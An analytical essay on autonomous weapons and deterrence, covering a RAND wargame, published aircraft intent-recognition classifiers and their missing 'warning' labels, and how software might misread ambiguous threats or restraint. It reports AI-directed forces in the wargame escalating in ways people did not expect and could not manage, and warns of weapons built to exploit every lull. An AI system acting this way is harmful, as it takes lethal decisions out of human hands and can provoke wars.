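Three years after the game, Steven Sacks, a US Marine Corps reservist, took up this problem in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023). He imagines an aggressor's crewed ships approaching a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that attack any foreign craft coming within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the weapons really behave predictably and whether the defender has convinced the aggressor that they do.

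| | The defender has convinced the aggressor | The defender has not convinced the aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons are predictable | Tripwire deterrence: both sides know what crossing the line will bring | Single-side uncertainty: only the defender knows |
| The weapons are unpredictable | Tripwire bluff: the aggressor believes in a reliability that does not exist | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what the weapons will do |

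Sacks considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of these. A bluff works only until the aggressor learns the truth. He therefore wants states to test autonomous weapons openly, so that adversaries can judge how the weapons behave, although he recognises that this would reveal things armed forces prefer to keep secret.

Even a tripwire that works perfectly has a drawback that Sacks's framework does not address. It deters because it responds to any crossing, whatever the reason, so a ship with a broken rudder or one carrying envoys would set it off just as an attacker would. The aggressor in Sacks's scenario is advancing with hostile intent, so the scenario never includes a ship that should be spared.

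The missile defences in the RAND exercise posed much less of this danger. They would fire at incoming missiles, so China could watch from a distance in reasonable safety. We can therefore infer little from its failure to react about whether the signal worked. China may have understood the message and respected it, understood it and been unimpressed, or never known about the setting. It next imposed the blockade, which avoided the missile defences. The exercise may have convinced China not to attack the fleet directly, or China may never have planned to.

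### Who decides and who is in the line of fire

RAND thought two factors were important: how autonomous a weapon is, and whether the forces in the field are mostly people or mostly machines. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged escalation least likely, and miscalculation least harmful, when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. People can step in before a clash gets out of hand, and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. The most dangerous arrangement is to have machines decide and people fight, because the machines make fast decisions that nobody can correct and people die as a result.

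Some invented numbers show how the two factors combine. Suppose that in 100 tense encounters human commanders provoke a clash by mistake 5 times, and machines do so 10 times. A side that loses machines in a clash retaliates one time in five, and a side that loses people retaliates four times in five. The expected number of retaliations is then:

| | Mostly machines in the field | Mostly people in the field |
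|---|---|---|
| People decide | 1 | 4 |
| Machines decide | 2 | 8 |

The best and worst cases match RAND's, but the order of the other two depends on the numbers used. If machines provoked 25 clashes instead of 10, an all-machine force would produce 5 retaliations, one more than an all-human force.

In the game, China came close to the most dangerous combination and its opponents to the safest, which fits what happened. China's AI-directed operations confused and provoked the allies. When the allies hit back, they killed a Chinese crew, and China retaliated. This explanation is plausible, but the game could not test it because the two sides differed in much more than their mix of people and machines. China also began by announcing that it would impose its will on the region, and a country playing that part might have escalated with any equipment.

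Using unmanned forces makes attacks less painful, but it may also make them more likely. In the wargame, both targets that China destroyed before anyone died were unmanned. In the invented example, a side is a quarter as likely to retaliate for losing a machine as for losing a crew. If its adversary attacked machines more than four times as readily as it would attack crews, the side would retaliate more often overall.

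Crews are also useful for deterrence partly because they are in danger. RAND concluded from the game that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones, which an attacker can destroy without killing a crew. Sacks explains the idea with an image from the strategist Glenn Snyder, who compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an attacker must break. In 1961 the United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin for this reason. The brigade could not have held the city for long, but the Soviet Union could not have attacked without killing Americans.

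RAND adds that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally's security. This is compatible with the previous point if allies mainly want protection while adversaries want to know what would provoke a war. Both statements are tentative, though, and RAND also warns that unmanned systems could make it harder to reassure allies.

Caution also put the allies at a disadvantage. They kept people in charge and put mostly machines at risk, but they spent much of the game reacting while China decided when to escalate. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports this as one of RAND's main lessons for Japan and the United States. The lesson is uncomfortable because it gives the more careful side a reason to hand more decisions to machines.

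### What RAND found and what it inferred

RAND's summary lists insights from the wargame separately from implications for deterrence. The insights include the use of autonomy settings to show resolve, and that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The implications include the claim that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

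Even the insight about speed is hard to match to particular moves. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The most likely examples are the attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft, where China was relying on AI. But the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account gives no times and does not specify which shots a machine fired without human approval. The side that kept people in charge decided to sink the submarine. By then the allies had seen a blockade, a sunken ship and several lost aircraft, and these events unfolded slowly enough for people to think about them.

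Burgess Laird, who co-wrote the report, explains the reasoning behind the claim about signals in a 2020 RAND commentary, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*. He imagines an adversary that reduces its operations to show restraint or make room for diplomacy. Autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack. They might also interpret a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent strike.

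Laird's first example depends entirely on the programming. A weapon built to exploit every opening is following its instructions literally when it treats a lull as an opening, so this is not a misreading. Different instructions could make it hold fire when the adversary does. His second example is a true misreading, but people make it too, and Laird acknowledges that signals are hard enough to interpret when humans make all the decisions. He expects machines to make the problem worse but offers no case in which one did.

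The game did not provide a fair test either, so far as the published moves show. A fair test would have required one side to send a conciliatory signal to a machine that could act on it. The closest thing to such a signal was the allied withdrawal at the end, and the only recorded response was China's declaration of victory. China, which relied on AI, watched the joint exercise without reacting, so it may even have read that show of force calmly.

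Later writers have not always distinguished the game's findings from RAND's inferences. Sacks states that recent wargames "have demonstrated" that autonomous systems are less capable of understanding signals. He cites page 66 of the RAND report, but the game is covered on pages 39 to 58. He also states that switching a weapon to autonomous mode can show determination, citing page 52, which is within the account of the game. A reader of his article would take both claims as results of the game, although RAND presents only the second that way.

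The game does illustrate people failing to understand a machine. The Americans saw the Chinese destroyer clearly but could not work out what it was for. This counts as a misreading if the Chinese players understood their AI's plan and intended it as a measured warning. If they were simply following advice that they could not explain either, they intended no message that the Americans could have misread.

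This second possibility is more troubling for deterrence. Brezhnev could make sense of the American alert of 1973 by thinking about Nixon's state of mind. When software has chosen the move, an analyst who looks for a human motive may infer one that never existed. RAND points out that deterrence now involves more than people trying to understand other people. The blockade is an example of people trying to understand a machine. The claim that machines misread threats is about machines trying to understand people, and people's difficulty in understanding a machine is not evidence for it.

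### What one game can establish

RAND called its report exploratory and recommended that others play more scenarios. Wong made a modest case for games by quoting Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. In her own game, for example, the team had imagined a war in which only robots would be lost, but the players' moves quickly led from the loss of robots to the deaths of sailors.

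A single game of this kind can show that a sequence of events is possible, but it gives almost no information about how likely that sequence is. Even if only one in twenty such games ended in a missile attack, a team that played once could happen to see one. The published account also did not include a comparison game with the same crisis and no autonomous systems, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation the machines caused.

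The players are another difficulty. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that players, umpires and rules all affect a wargame's result, and that most games are played too few times to separate these influences. They add that games strongly bias players towards action. People who have set aside a day to play at a crisis want something to happen, while a real government facing a puzzling one-ship blockade might wait a month to see what came of it.

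This bias makes the reasons for a move more informative than the move itself. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that a game played only once or twice is valuable largely for how and why its players make their decisions, so the discussion afterwards is essential. For the RAND game, the most useful questions would be whether the Chinese players could explain the blockade and which explanations the Americans considered before giving up. The answers would help show whether the blockade was a signal the Americans failed to understand or was not a signal at all.

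Researchers have since run better-controlled games. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. All the players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the organisers varied how much each group knew about a rival's use of AI. This design gives better evidence that any difference between the groups came from that knowledge.

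A similar test of RAND's ideas about people and machines would be expensive. Each side could have any of four combinations of decision-makers and forces, which makes 16 pairings. Playing each pairing ten times would take 160 games, each with new players so that nobody had learned from an earlier round. League and Dawson doubt that even a well-funded programme could run all the experiments needed with human players. They propose using AI models instead, which can complete hundreds of games in hours. They accept that such games reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. The models are, however, the right subject for research on how software interprets threats.

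## How software turns military behaviour into a judgement of intent

The RAND game did not establish how software would interpret a show of force. Intent classifiers for aircraft are easier to examine, because their designers publish the inputs, the possible answers and the test results. The classifiers described here are research models, mostly from China, and the systems that armed forces use may differ.

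### From radar track to label

Teng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, describe a classifier for close combat between drones. Every half second it takes in 16 facts about an encounter. They include the altitude, speed and acceleration of both aircraft, the distance between them, the enemy's heading, and its current manoeuvre, which comes from a list of eleven such as "climb" and "left dive". Others record whether the enemy's radars and jamming equipment are on. The program turns these facts into a label in five steps:

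1. It collects twelve consecutive readings, which cover about six seconds of flight.
2. It rescales every number to between 0 and 1, so that an altitude in thousands of metres doesn't drown out a radar switch that is either off (0) or on (1).
3. It passes the readings through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network that carries a running summary from one reading to the next. The new summary is (1 − z) × the old summary + z × a candidate based on the latest reading. Training teaches the network how to set z, which lies between 0 and 1. With z at 0.1 the summary barely changes, and with z at 0.9 the candidate mostly replaces it. A second GRU goes through the readings backwards, which makes the model bidirectional.
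4. An attention layer gives each of the twelve moments a weight, so that the most informative ones count for more.
5. A final layer gives each of seven intentions a probability, and the program outputs the likeliest. The seven are attack, feint, penetration of the defences, surveillance, reconnaissance, electronic interference and retreat.

The last step selects the intention with the highest probability, with no minimum threshold. The label can therefore be "attack" at a probability of 30 per cent, if every other intention scores lower, but not at 45 per cent if another intention scores 50. A force that wanted an alarm could instead set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be. If missing an attack is four times as harmful as a false alarm, an alarm is worthwhile once the probability of attack exceeds 20 per cent.

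A bare label can also hide conflicting results inside the software. *KGTLIR* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines a neural network with a knowledge graph, a database of facts about aircraft and how they relate to different missions. In one example, the network gives attack 35 per cent and another intention 65 per cent, while the knowledge graph gives them 48 and 13 per cent. The program multiplies the two figures for each intention and rescales the results, which puts attack at 66 per cent, so it outputs "attack". A commander who saw only that word would not know that the network had rated the other intention almost twice as likely.

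"Intention" has a narrow meaning in this research. Teng and colleagues also tried to gain time by predicting the twelfth reading from the earlier ones. Their model was right 89.7 per cent of the time for predictions half a second ahead, but only about 70 per cent for a full second. By contrast, the Politburo in October 1973 was trying to judge what the American government would do over the following days.

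### What the accuracy figures measure

Teng and colleagues' classifier labelled 90.5 per cent of its test samples correctly when it had all twelve readings. Later models score higher. *Attention-Enhanced Contrastive BiLSTM for UAV Intention Recognition Under Information Uncertainty* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.25 per cent accuracy for a network that uses nine facts per reading and six labels, and Cao and colleagues report 98.48 per cent.

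Much of this apparent progress probably comes from testing on different data. When Niu and colleagues ran a bidirectional GRU with attention on their own data, it scored 95.96 per cent, about five points more than Teng and colleagues had reported for a network of that kind. Teng and colleagues had also somewhat inflated their own result by reporting the best test score from 200 rounds of training. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) point out in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* that the field has no common public dataset that would allow a fair ranking.

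A high score also requires good sensor data. Niu and colleagues' program fills gaps in a track by drawing a smooth curve through the neighbouring readings. Its accuracy falls to 97 per cent when a tenth of the data is missing and to 73 per cent when half is missing.

The larger difficulty is that rules and expert judgement determine which answers count as correct. Teng and colleagues took 10,000 samples from a combat simulator, had a computer label them according to rules, and had experts correct the ambiguous ones. Cao and colleagues also used a simulator and had experts revise the labels. Bhutia and colleagues generated their own flight paths and counted an aircraft as attacking whenever it pointed at the observer's aircraft and came closer. Their classifier receives these same facts as inputs, along with an estimate of the aircraft's type, so its 93 per cent accuracy mostly measures how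 well it reproduces that definition. None of the three datasets includes real enemy pilots whose actual intent could be used to check the labels.

Attacks make up 18 per cent of Teng and colleagues' samples, a much larger share than they would in ordinary surveillance. When predicting half a second ahead, the model caught 91 per cent of attacks, and 82 per cent of its attack labels were right. If the test samples had the same share of attacks as the whole dataset, the model mistook about 4 per cent of the other aircraft for attackers.

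If only 20 of every 1,000 aircraft were attacking, the model would catch 18 of them and raise about 42 false alarms, so only 30 per cent of its attack labels would be right. The true figure might be higher, since many of the false alarms come from feints, which, like attacks, would presumably be rarer in peacetime.

The most relevant result for deterrence in this research is that networks confuse attacks and feints. Teng et al. and Cao et al. both found this and attributed it to the similarity of the two behaviours, since a pilot faking an attack flies as an attacker would. Better networks have reduced the error in simulation, perhaps because simulated feints still differ slightly from simulated attacks. If a feint were good enough, a network could not distinguish it from an attack by its track.

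### No label for a warning

None of the label lists described so far includes a display meant as a warning. Niu and colleagues also tabulate the label lists from five other papers, each with four to eight labels. The longest includes refuelling, transport and civil flight, but none of the five includes a warning or a show of force.

"Feint" is the closest label for a warning, because both can imitate an attack. Niu and colleagues define a feint as simulating an attack to deceive the enemy. But a deterrent signal fails if the enemy believes an attack is under way, which is the belief a feint is meant to create. If a classifier labelled a warning as a feint, its user would at least learn that no attack was coming there, but might also conclude that the real attack was somewhere else.

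Bhutia and colleagues' system classifies aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, based partly on their type. It puts bombers, fighters and missiles in the highest threat class. It labels an aircraft in this class hostile if the aircraft is pointing at the observer and getting closer, and suspicious otherwise. A correctly identified bomber can therefore never be labelled non-hostile, even when it is flying away.

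If a bomber flew toward a warship as a warning and turned back at a safe distance, the system would label it suspicious, then hostile, then suspicious again. One of the published demonstrations, with a fighter, produces this sequence. The program also discards its accumulated evidence whenever a new reading conflicts with it too strongly. This helps it respond when a target really changes its behaviour, but it could also lead the program to assess the approach and the turn separately, even though it takes both to make the flight a warning.

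A show of force usually involves more than one aircraft. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A data-knowledge dual-driven method for formation target intention recognition*, classify whole formations as attacking, scouting or jamming, with up to 98 per cent accuracy on 1,000 test cases. They describe an attacking formation as one that flies fast toward a defended site, comes steadily closer, and climbs or dives. Bombers on a warning flight might do all of this. The method also uses whether the share of aircraft individually judged to have a given intention exceeds a set level. If an earlier program has mistaken each bomber for an attacker, the error carries over to the formation.

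One possible remedy is to add a label for everything else. *A Framework and Method for Intention Recognition to Counter Drones* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to protect electricity substations. The system recognises crop spraying, flights around wind turbines and power-line inspection, and puts all flights whose purpose it doesn't recognise in a category called free flight. It then only estimates how dangerous these flights are, using a threat score that is higher the closer the drone's course will bring it to the substation, the sooner it will get there and the lower it is flying. A drone sent as a warning would probably score highly, since it would have to come close for anyone to notice it.

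These omissions are reasonable given the designers' aims. A pilot with seconds to react needs to know whether the other aircraft is getting into position to fire, and can leave diplomacy to others. The missing label becomes a problem when the same output reaches people or programs deciding how a state should respond in a crisis.

### How a missing label changes the answer

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how much one missing label can matter. Suppose software monitors an adversary's bomber bases and detects a surge, meaning an unusually large number of takeoffs. The adversary could be starting an attack, sending a deterrent signal or holding a routine exercise.

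| | Attack | Signal | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the surge | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Chance of a surge in each case | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Product of the two | 0.018 | 0.108 | 0.040 |
| Probability after the surge | 11% | 65% | 24% |

Each figure in the last row is one of the products divided by the sum of all three, which is 0.166. The surge is most likely a signal, and the probability of an attack is 11 per cent.

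If the software no longer has the signal label and its training data contained no warnings, it has to divide the probability between attack and routine. Attack then gets 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.040), or 31 per cent, although the bombers and the sensors are the same as before.

Suppose the adversary fears its message isn't getting through, so it sends up more bombers than almost any exercise would involve. The chance of seeing such a display is still 0.9 if the adversary is attacking, but is now also 0.9 if it is signalling and only 0.01 if it is holding an exercise. The probability of attack falls slightly, to 10 per cent, with three labels, but rises to 69 per cent with two.

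A state sends a costly signal by doing something it would not do for everyday reasons, so that observers rule out an ordinary exercise. When this works, the software lowers the probability it assigns to "routine". A system with the labels "routine", "signal" and "attack" moves most of that probability to "signal", but a system with only "routine" and "attack" moves all of it to "attack". The two-label system therefore misreads a warning more severely when the warning is stronger.

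The effect on decisions depends on how the force uses the output. With an alarm threshold of one in five, both displays would trigger an alarm in the two-label system but not in the three-label one. If the two-label software reported only the most likely label, it would label the ordinary surge as routine and the emphatic one as an attack.

Real two-outcome systems exist. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Intent Recognition for Incoming Vehicles Based on Deep Learning*, calculate probabilities of attack and non-attack for each incoming vehicle. But the 31 and 69 per cent figures would apply to such a system only if its training data left warnings out. Designers who included warnings without giving them their own label would have to put them under one of the other two, with very different results:

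| Treatment of warnings in the training data | Probability of "attack", ordinary surge | Probability of "attack", emphatic surge |
|---|---|---|
| Own label | 11% | 10% |
| Left out | 31% | 69% |
| Labelled as routine | 11% | 10% |
| Labelled as attacks | 76% | 96% |

Labelling warnings as routine gives the right probability of attack but defeats the purpose of the signal. The software would report a 90 per cent chance that the emphatic display was routine, and a commander who believed it might take the step the adversary was trying to prevent. Labelling warnings as attacks gives the worst result. A rule like Bhutia and colleagues', which treats any aircraft as attacking if it points at the observer and gets closer, would mislabel every warning flight that came straight at its audience.

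The calculation also assumes that an attacker would be as likely as before to make the emphatic display. If the display included announcing the flight by radio beforehand, an attacker counting on surprise would rarely make it. If the chance of an attacker making the display were 0.1 instead of 0.9, even the two-label system would put the probability of attack at only 20 per cent. But the software would have to take the announcement into account, and none of the aircraft classifiers described here has an input for one.

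### Too few crises to learn from

Adding a signal label would require training examples of signals. Niu and colleagues trained their network on 12,800 samples, including more than 2,000 attacks. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that data from real combat are scarce and that experts struggle to tell one intention from another. Data on signals in nuclear crises are even scarcer, with eleven years between the American alerts of 1962 and 1973.

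The few real examples, such as Brezhnev's letter of October 1973, are also hard to label, because a peaceful outcome does not show what a state intended. When bombers take off and no attack follows, the government may have meant only to warn, or it may have planned to attack and been deterred. A programmer who labelled every such case as a signal would teach the software that planned attacks are rarer than they are, and would hide the cases in which deterrence worked.

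Exercises are hard to distinguish from preparations for an attack because armed forces design them to resemble war, and an attacker has good reason to make its preparations look like an exercise. The two will therefore share many features no matter how many examples a designer collects.

Some researchers add artificial data to their datasets. *IH-TCGAN* describes a generative adversarial network for this purpose, in which one network produces artificial samples and another is trained to distinguish them from the originals. This can help when a label has too few examples, but it cannot supply a label that the original data lack. The original data in this case have six labels, much like those in the other datasets.

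Software trained on simulations also has to work in a world that differs from them. *A novel air target intention recognition method* notes that existing deep-learning methods assume that the test data follow the same pattern as the training data, and that accuracy can fall when they do not. It proposes giving some training samples more weight to compensate. In *Joint Intention and Trajectory Prediction for USVs in Game Environments*, a study of unmanned boats, software recognised the intentions of intruding boats with 94.9 per cent accuracy in simulation and 88 per cent with physical prototypes in a harbour basin. The error rate more than doubled even though the researchers were still running the boats themselves, and a real crisis would differ from the simulator in many more ways.

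### What better design can fix

Defenders of these systems can fairly say that most of the faults described so far come from particular design choices. In the bomber example, restoring one label cut the probability of attack from 31 to 11 per cent without any new sensor. Designers could also add context, such as the dates of known exercises. If the surge falls on the first day of an annual exercise, when the chance of a routine surge is 0.5 instead of 0.05, the probability of attack falls to about 3 per cent with three labels and 4 per cent with two. The missing label then hardly matters.

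But an adversary can exploit this by attacking under cover of an exercise. If attackers prefer such days, so that the initial probability of attack on one is 6 per cent, the estimate based on the three labels rises back to 10 per cent. Context helps most when the adversary can't choose it or doesn't know that the software uses it.

A system can also report uncertainty. Bhutia and colleagues argue that in combat an uncertain answer is better than a wrong one. When their software cannot distinguish a bomber from an airliner, which can fly in much the same way, it reports that the aircraft is one or the other. In their tests, this approach misclassified 251 one-second bomber segments, compared with 475 for a standard way of combining the evidence. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts "bomber or airliner" as correct for a bomber. Still, a commander who receives that answer knows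 to look again. In a crisis, a similar answer of "attack or signal" would be more useful than a confident choice between the two.

Designers can also calibrate the probabilities, so that about 10 per cent of the cases to which the software gives a 10 per cent chance of attack really are attacks. Checking this requires many cases with known outcomes. If an intelligence service had watched 50 bomber surges and no attack had followed any of them, the true rate of attack after a surge could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The initial probabilities are also hard to establish. In the example, the three-label system would put the probability of attack after the ordinary surge at 3 per cent if the initial probability were 0.5 per cent, and at 27 per cent if it were 6 per cent. The software can calculate either answer correctly, but someone has to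 choose the initial probability, and that choice is a judgement about the adversary.

People have no more crises to learn from than software does, and an analyst who knew only about the bombers would do no better than a good program. Neither can distinguish between two intentions that produce the same evidence. Doing better requires evidence that differs between them, such as a letter, an informant or long acquaintance with the other side's leader. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model deception. An adversary could deceive the software by imitating the features it relies on.

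Deterrent signals also fit badly into any list of intentions. A classifier assumes an aircraft's intention is already settled when sensors observe it. But a state that sends a warning may intend to attack if the other side takes a certain step and to go home if it does not. "Attack" and "signal" are then both partly right, and which one turns out to be true depends on what the side using the software does next. A designer could replace the single label with two probabilities of attack, one if that side goes ahead and one if it holds back. But training such a system would require knowing what the adversary would have done in the case that did not happen, which no sensor records.

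## Deliberate ambiguity and signals of restraint

A warning is easiest to interpret when the sender states both the condition and the response, as in "If you blockade the island, we will fight." A deliberately ambiguous warning leaves out part of this. A signal of restraint may include no statement, and sometimes no visible act. RAND expected machines to do worst with signals of restraint.

### Why states leave threats vague

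For decades the United States has declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. This discourages Beijing from attacking, since the United States might intervene, and discourages Taipei from declaring independence and provoking an attack, since it can't count on American help. A firm American promise to defend Taiwan would deter Beijing more strongly but restrain Taipei less.

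Ambiguity also gives leaders room to back down. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not for abandoning ambiguous ones. In Fearon's terms, an ambiguous threat barely ties the sender's hands, so it should be less convincing.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this by asking British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the vague version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, and added only that Russia could detect their use. In the explicit versions, he threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Of 800 members of the public, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56 per cent if it defied an explicit one. Among 117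 members of parliament, the average estimate of that risk rose only from 34 per cent to about 39. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because respondents given the explicit versions also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Explicit threats also had a disadvantage for the sender, because they made the public more willing to raise defence spending.

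A threat can also be uncertain because the sender does not fully control what happens next. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over an island is hard to believe, because doing so would be suicidal. But he can believably take a step that might escalate beyond his control. Schelling compared this to two mountain climbers roped together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and take the other with him. The risk need not be large. If a challenger would gain 4 by seizing the island and lose 100 in a nuclear war, a 4 per cent chance of war is enough to deter it.

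Software could miss such a threat if it predicted only what the other leader would choose. No sensible leader would choose nuclear war, so a program that assumed he was sensible would put the risk at zero.

Sometimes a government is simply inconsistent. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump called arms sales to Taiwan a bargaining chip and said he did not want to fight a war 9,500 miles away, according to the Chinese news report *特朗普的言论意味着对台政策发生重大转变？* (凤凰网, 2026). Sim's *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* (2026) reports that in June the American diplomat Michael DeSombre confirmed that the long-standing policy remained in place. An AI system given both statements would have to determine whose words count for more and whether the contradiction was intentional. People find this difficult too. According to 凤凰网, the former American diplomat Chas Freeman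 told the broadcaster Phoenix TV that it was too early to speak of a major change, but that strategic ambiguity was turning into strategic hesitation. The contradictions have deepened uncertainty in Taipei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*.

### Three ways to read an unclear threat

Suppose a state is planning to blockade an island, and the island's protector announces that interfering with shipping "would have grave consequences". The state's decision-support system models three possible responses from the protector: protesting, forcing some ships through, or going to war. It then compares a full blockade, inspecting some ships, and leaving shipping alone. The table gives invented gains and losses for the state.

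| | Protest (60%) | Forces ships through (25%) | War (15%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full blockade | 10 | −5 | −50 | −2.75 | −50 |
| Inspections | 4 | 2 | −10 | 1.4 | −10 |
| Leave shipping alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the same threat, probabilities and stakes, a system's recommendation depends on how it handles the ambiguity. A system that picks the most likely meaning expects a protest and recommends the full blockade. One that averages over the possible meanings recommends inspections, and one that assumes the worst recommends leaving shipping alone.

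An ambiguous threat works by making the adversary worry about an unlikely disaster, so it fails against a system that acts only on the likeliest meaning. Suppose the chance of war rises and the chance of a protest alone falls by the same amount. That system would keep recommending the full blockade until the chance of war reached 37.5 per cent, when the blockade's average result would be a loss of about 16. The averaging system would switch to inspections when the chance of war reached about 6 per cent, and would recommend leaving shipping alone once it passed 25 per cent.

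Threats that leave something to chance are especially easy to miss in this way. If a standoff carries a 1 per cent risk of war each day, peace is always the most likely outcome for the next day, but the risk of war within 30 days is 26 per cent. The aircraft classifiers that output only their most likely label would miss this risk if someone used them to interpret threats.

Assuming the worst leads to the most peaceful choice in the table only because the protector there spares a state that leaves shipping alone. Suppose the software also allows for the protector attacking regardless. If the state would lose 60 by waiting for that attack, and 30 by striking first whatever the protector planned, a system that assumes the worst recommends striking first, however unlikely the attack is.

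Averaging comes closest to what the sender of an ambiguous threat wants, but it requires probabilities that nobody can check against a long record of similar threats. People also disagree about these probabilities. In the British experiment, about a third of the public thought that defying the vague warning would probably bring a nuclear attack, and the rest did not.

### Reading what an adversary does not do

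A state can show restraint by holding fire, withdrawing forces or keeping a communication channel open. Others recognize the restraint by comparing what the state did with what they expected it to do. Software that processes only actions can miss this signal. The aircraft classifiers can classify only tracks, and an aircraft that stays on the ground doesn't produce one. If a state spares an enemy headquarters so that someone is left to order a ceasefire, targeting software may record only that the building is still standing, which is also what it would record if a missile had missed.

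In early 2026 Chinese military aircraft stopped flying near Taiwan. Reed, Walberg and colleagues, in *All Quiet in the Taiwan Strait?*, found that Taiwan's defence ministry reported none from 27 February to 5 March, not even on routine training flights. The Washington Times (2026) gives a longer gap, from 28 February to 10 March. The pause could have been a concession before a planned summit between Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Alternatively, the air force may have been saving fuel or recovering from a purge of its commanders, or the forces may have been regrouping for an attack. Since all three explanations would account for the lack of flights, Reed and colleagues looked at what else each would have caused.

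| Explanation | What else it should have caused | What observers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Concession before the summit | A long pause, with routine flights continuing farther from Taiwan | Routine flights stopped too, and flying soon resumed |
| Fuel shortage or disrupted command | Less activity in other regions | Air and naval patrols continued in the South China Sea, and surveillance aircraft flew past Okinawa |
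| Regrouping for an attack or major exercise | Unusual movements of ships and supplies | No clear signs of these |
| Holidays and the annual meeting of China's legislature | Fewer flights at the same time in other years | Usually fewer, but rarely none |

Reed and colleagues concluded that no single cause explained the pause, though the holidays and the meeting probably contributed.

How surprising the pause in Chinese military flights near Taiwan seemed depended on the period used for comparison. An analyst quoted by ABC17 News said that five aircraft had once made headlines, whereas now zero was unusual. Brian Hart of CSIS, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Sharp drop in Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan raises questions* (2026), said that flights into Taiwan's air defence zone fall to zero or nearly zero every year around the meeting of China's legislature. If the chance of no flights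 on an ordinary day were one in ten, a program that treated each day as independent would calculate the chance of seven empty days in a row as one in ten million, and might classify the pause as a deliberate message. If it compared the week with the same week in earlier years, it would rate the pause as only somewhat unusual.

A state planning an attack can also feign restraint so that its target relaxes. The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* reports that some officials suspected Beijing of creating a false impression of peace to discourage American arms sales. It finds this unlikely, partly because flights had not fallen before earlier summits. According to WTOP's *What to know about the falloff in China's military flights around Taiwan* (2026), Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, pointed out that the Chinese navy was still active and warned against relying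 on a single sign such as missing aircraft. This was sensible advice for both people and software. Taiwan detected 26 Chinese aircraft on 15 March, but nobody can say which analysts interpreted the pause correctly without knowing why the flights stopped.

### The missiles that left their garrisons

A simulation can solve this problem by recording what each side meant. Long Term Strategy Group's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), a study for the Pentagon, describes a one-day game in which human teams played the United States, Japan and China. The scenario was set in 2020 and began with China seizing two Japanese islands, and the game covered about three weeks of the crisis. The players were academics, military officers and researchers from the group.

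Early in the game, the Chinese team moved some of its DF-31 intercontinental nuclear missiles out of their garrisons and into hiding, solely to protect them. American intelligence detected the movement. The American team concluded that China was deliberately showing its resolve, and sent ballistic missile submarines out of port.

The American players correctly saw that the missiles had moved, but they mistook a protective measure for a show of resolve. The missiles were going into hiding, which suggested protection, because a state that wants to send a message usually wants others to see it. But this was weak evidence, since China could have expected satellites to notice the empty garrisons. Software given only the report that missiles had left would have had no better basis for telling the two motives apart. A rule that treated every departure as preparation for launch would have been further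 from the truth than the American team was.

China later sent its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea, this time intending the United States to see them and recognise its resolve. American intelligence never reported the movement, so the American team missed the message, although it had earlier responded to one that China had not sent.

The game also included signals of restraint. When China attacked Japanese forces farther from the occupied islands, it avoided positions where Americans were visibly present, hoping to keep the United States out of the war. One player on the Japanese team correctly worked out that China was trying to limit the conflict. But the Japanese team felt it had to respond for political reasons, and the American team joined the fighting because the strikes had endangered its personnel. The United States then used precise cruise missiles to destroy a single radar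 on the Chinese mainland. The Chinese players thought real Chinese planners might recognise this as a limited strike, but said their next move would still have been to attack American and Japanese carriers and amphibious ships.

The players were experts, and probably had more in common with one another than real governments in Washington and Beijing would. They still misjudged the missile movement, and the war continued even where someone recognised restraint. Like the RAND wargame, this was a single game, but it shows that a machine could match this human baseline without being good at interpreting signals, and that understanding an adversary's restraint is sometimes not enough to stop a war.

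### Empathy and automatic threats

In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) applies his argument about the need for human empathy and judgement to a state that wants to show resolve while signalling that it will hold fire for now. Movements meant to show resolve can look like preparations for an attack, so an observer has to consider both why the state is making them and why it has not gone further. In an earlier article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Johnson raises the same concern as RAND's Burgess Laird about software programmed to seek tactical advantage.

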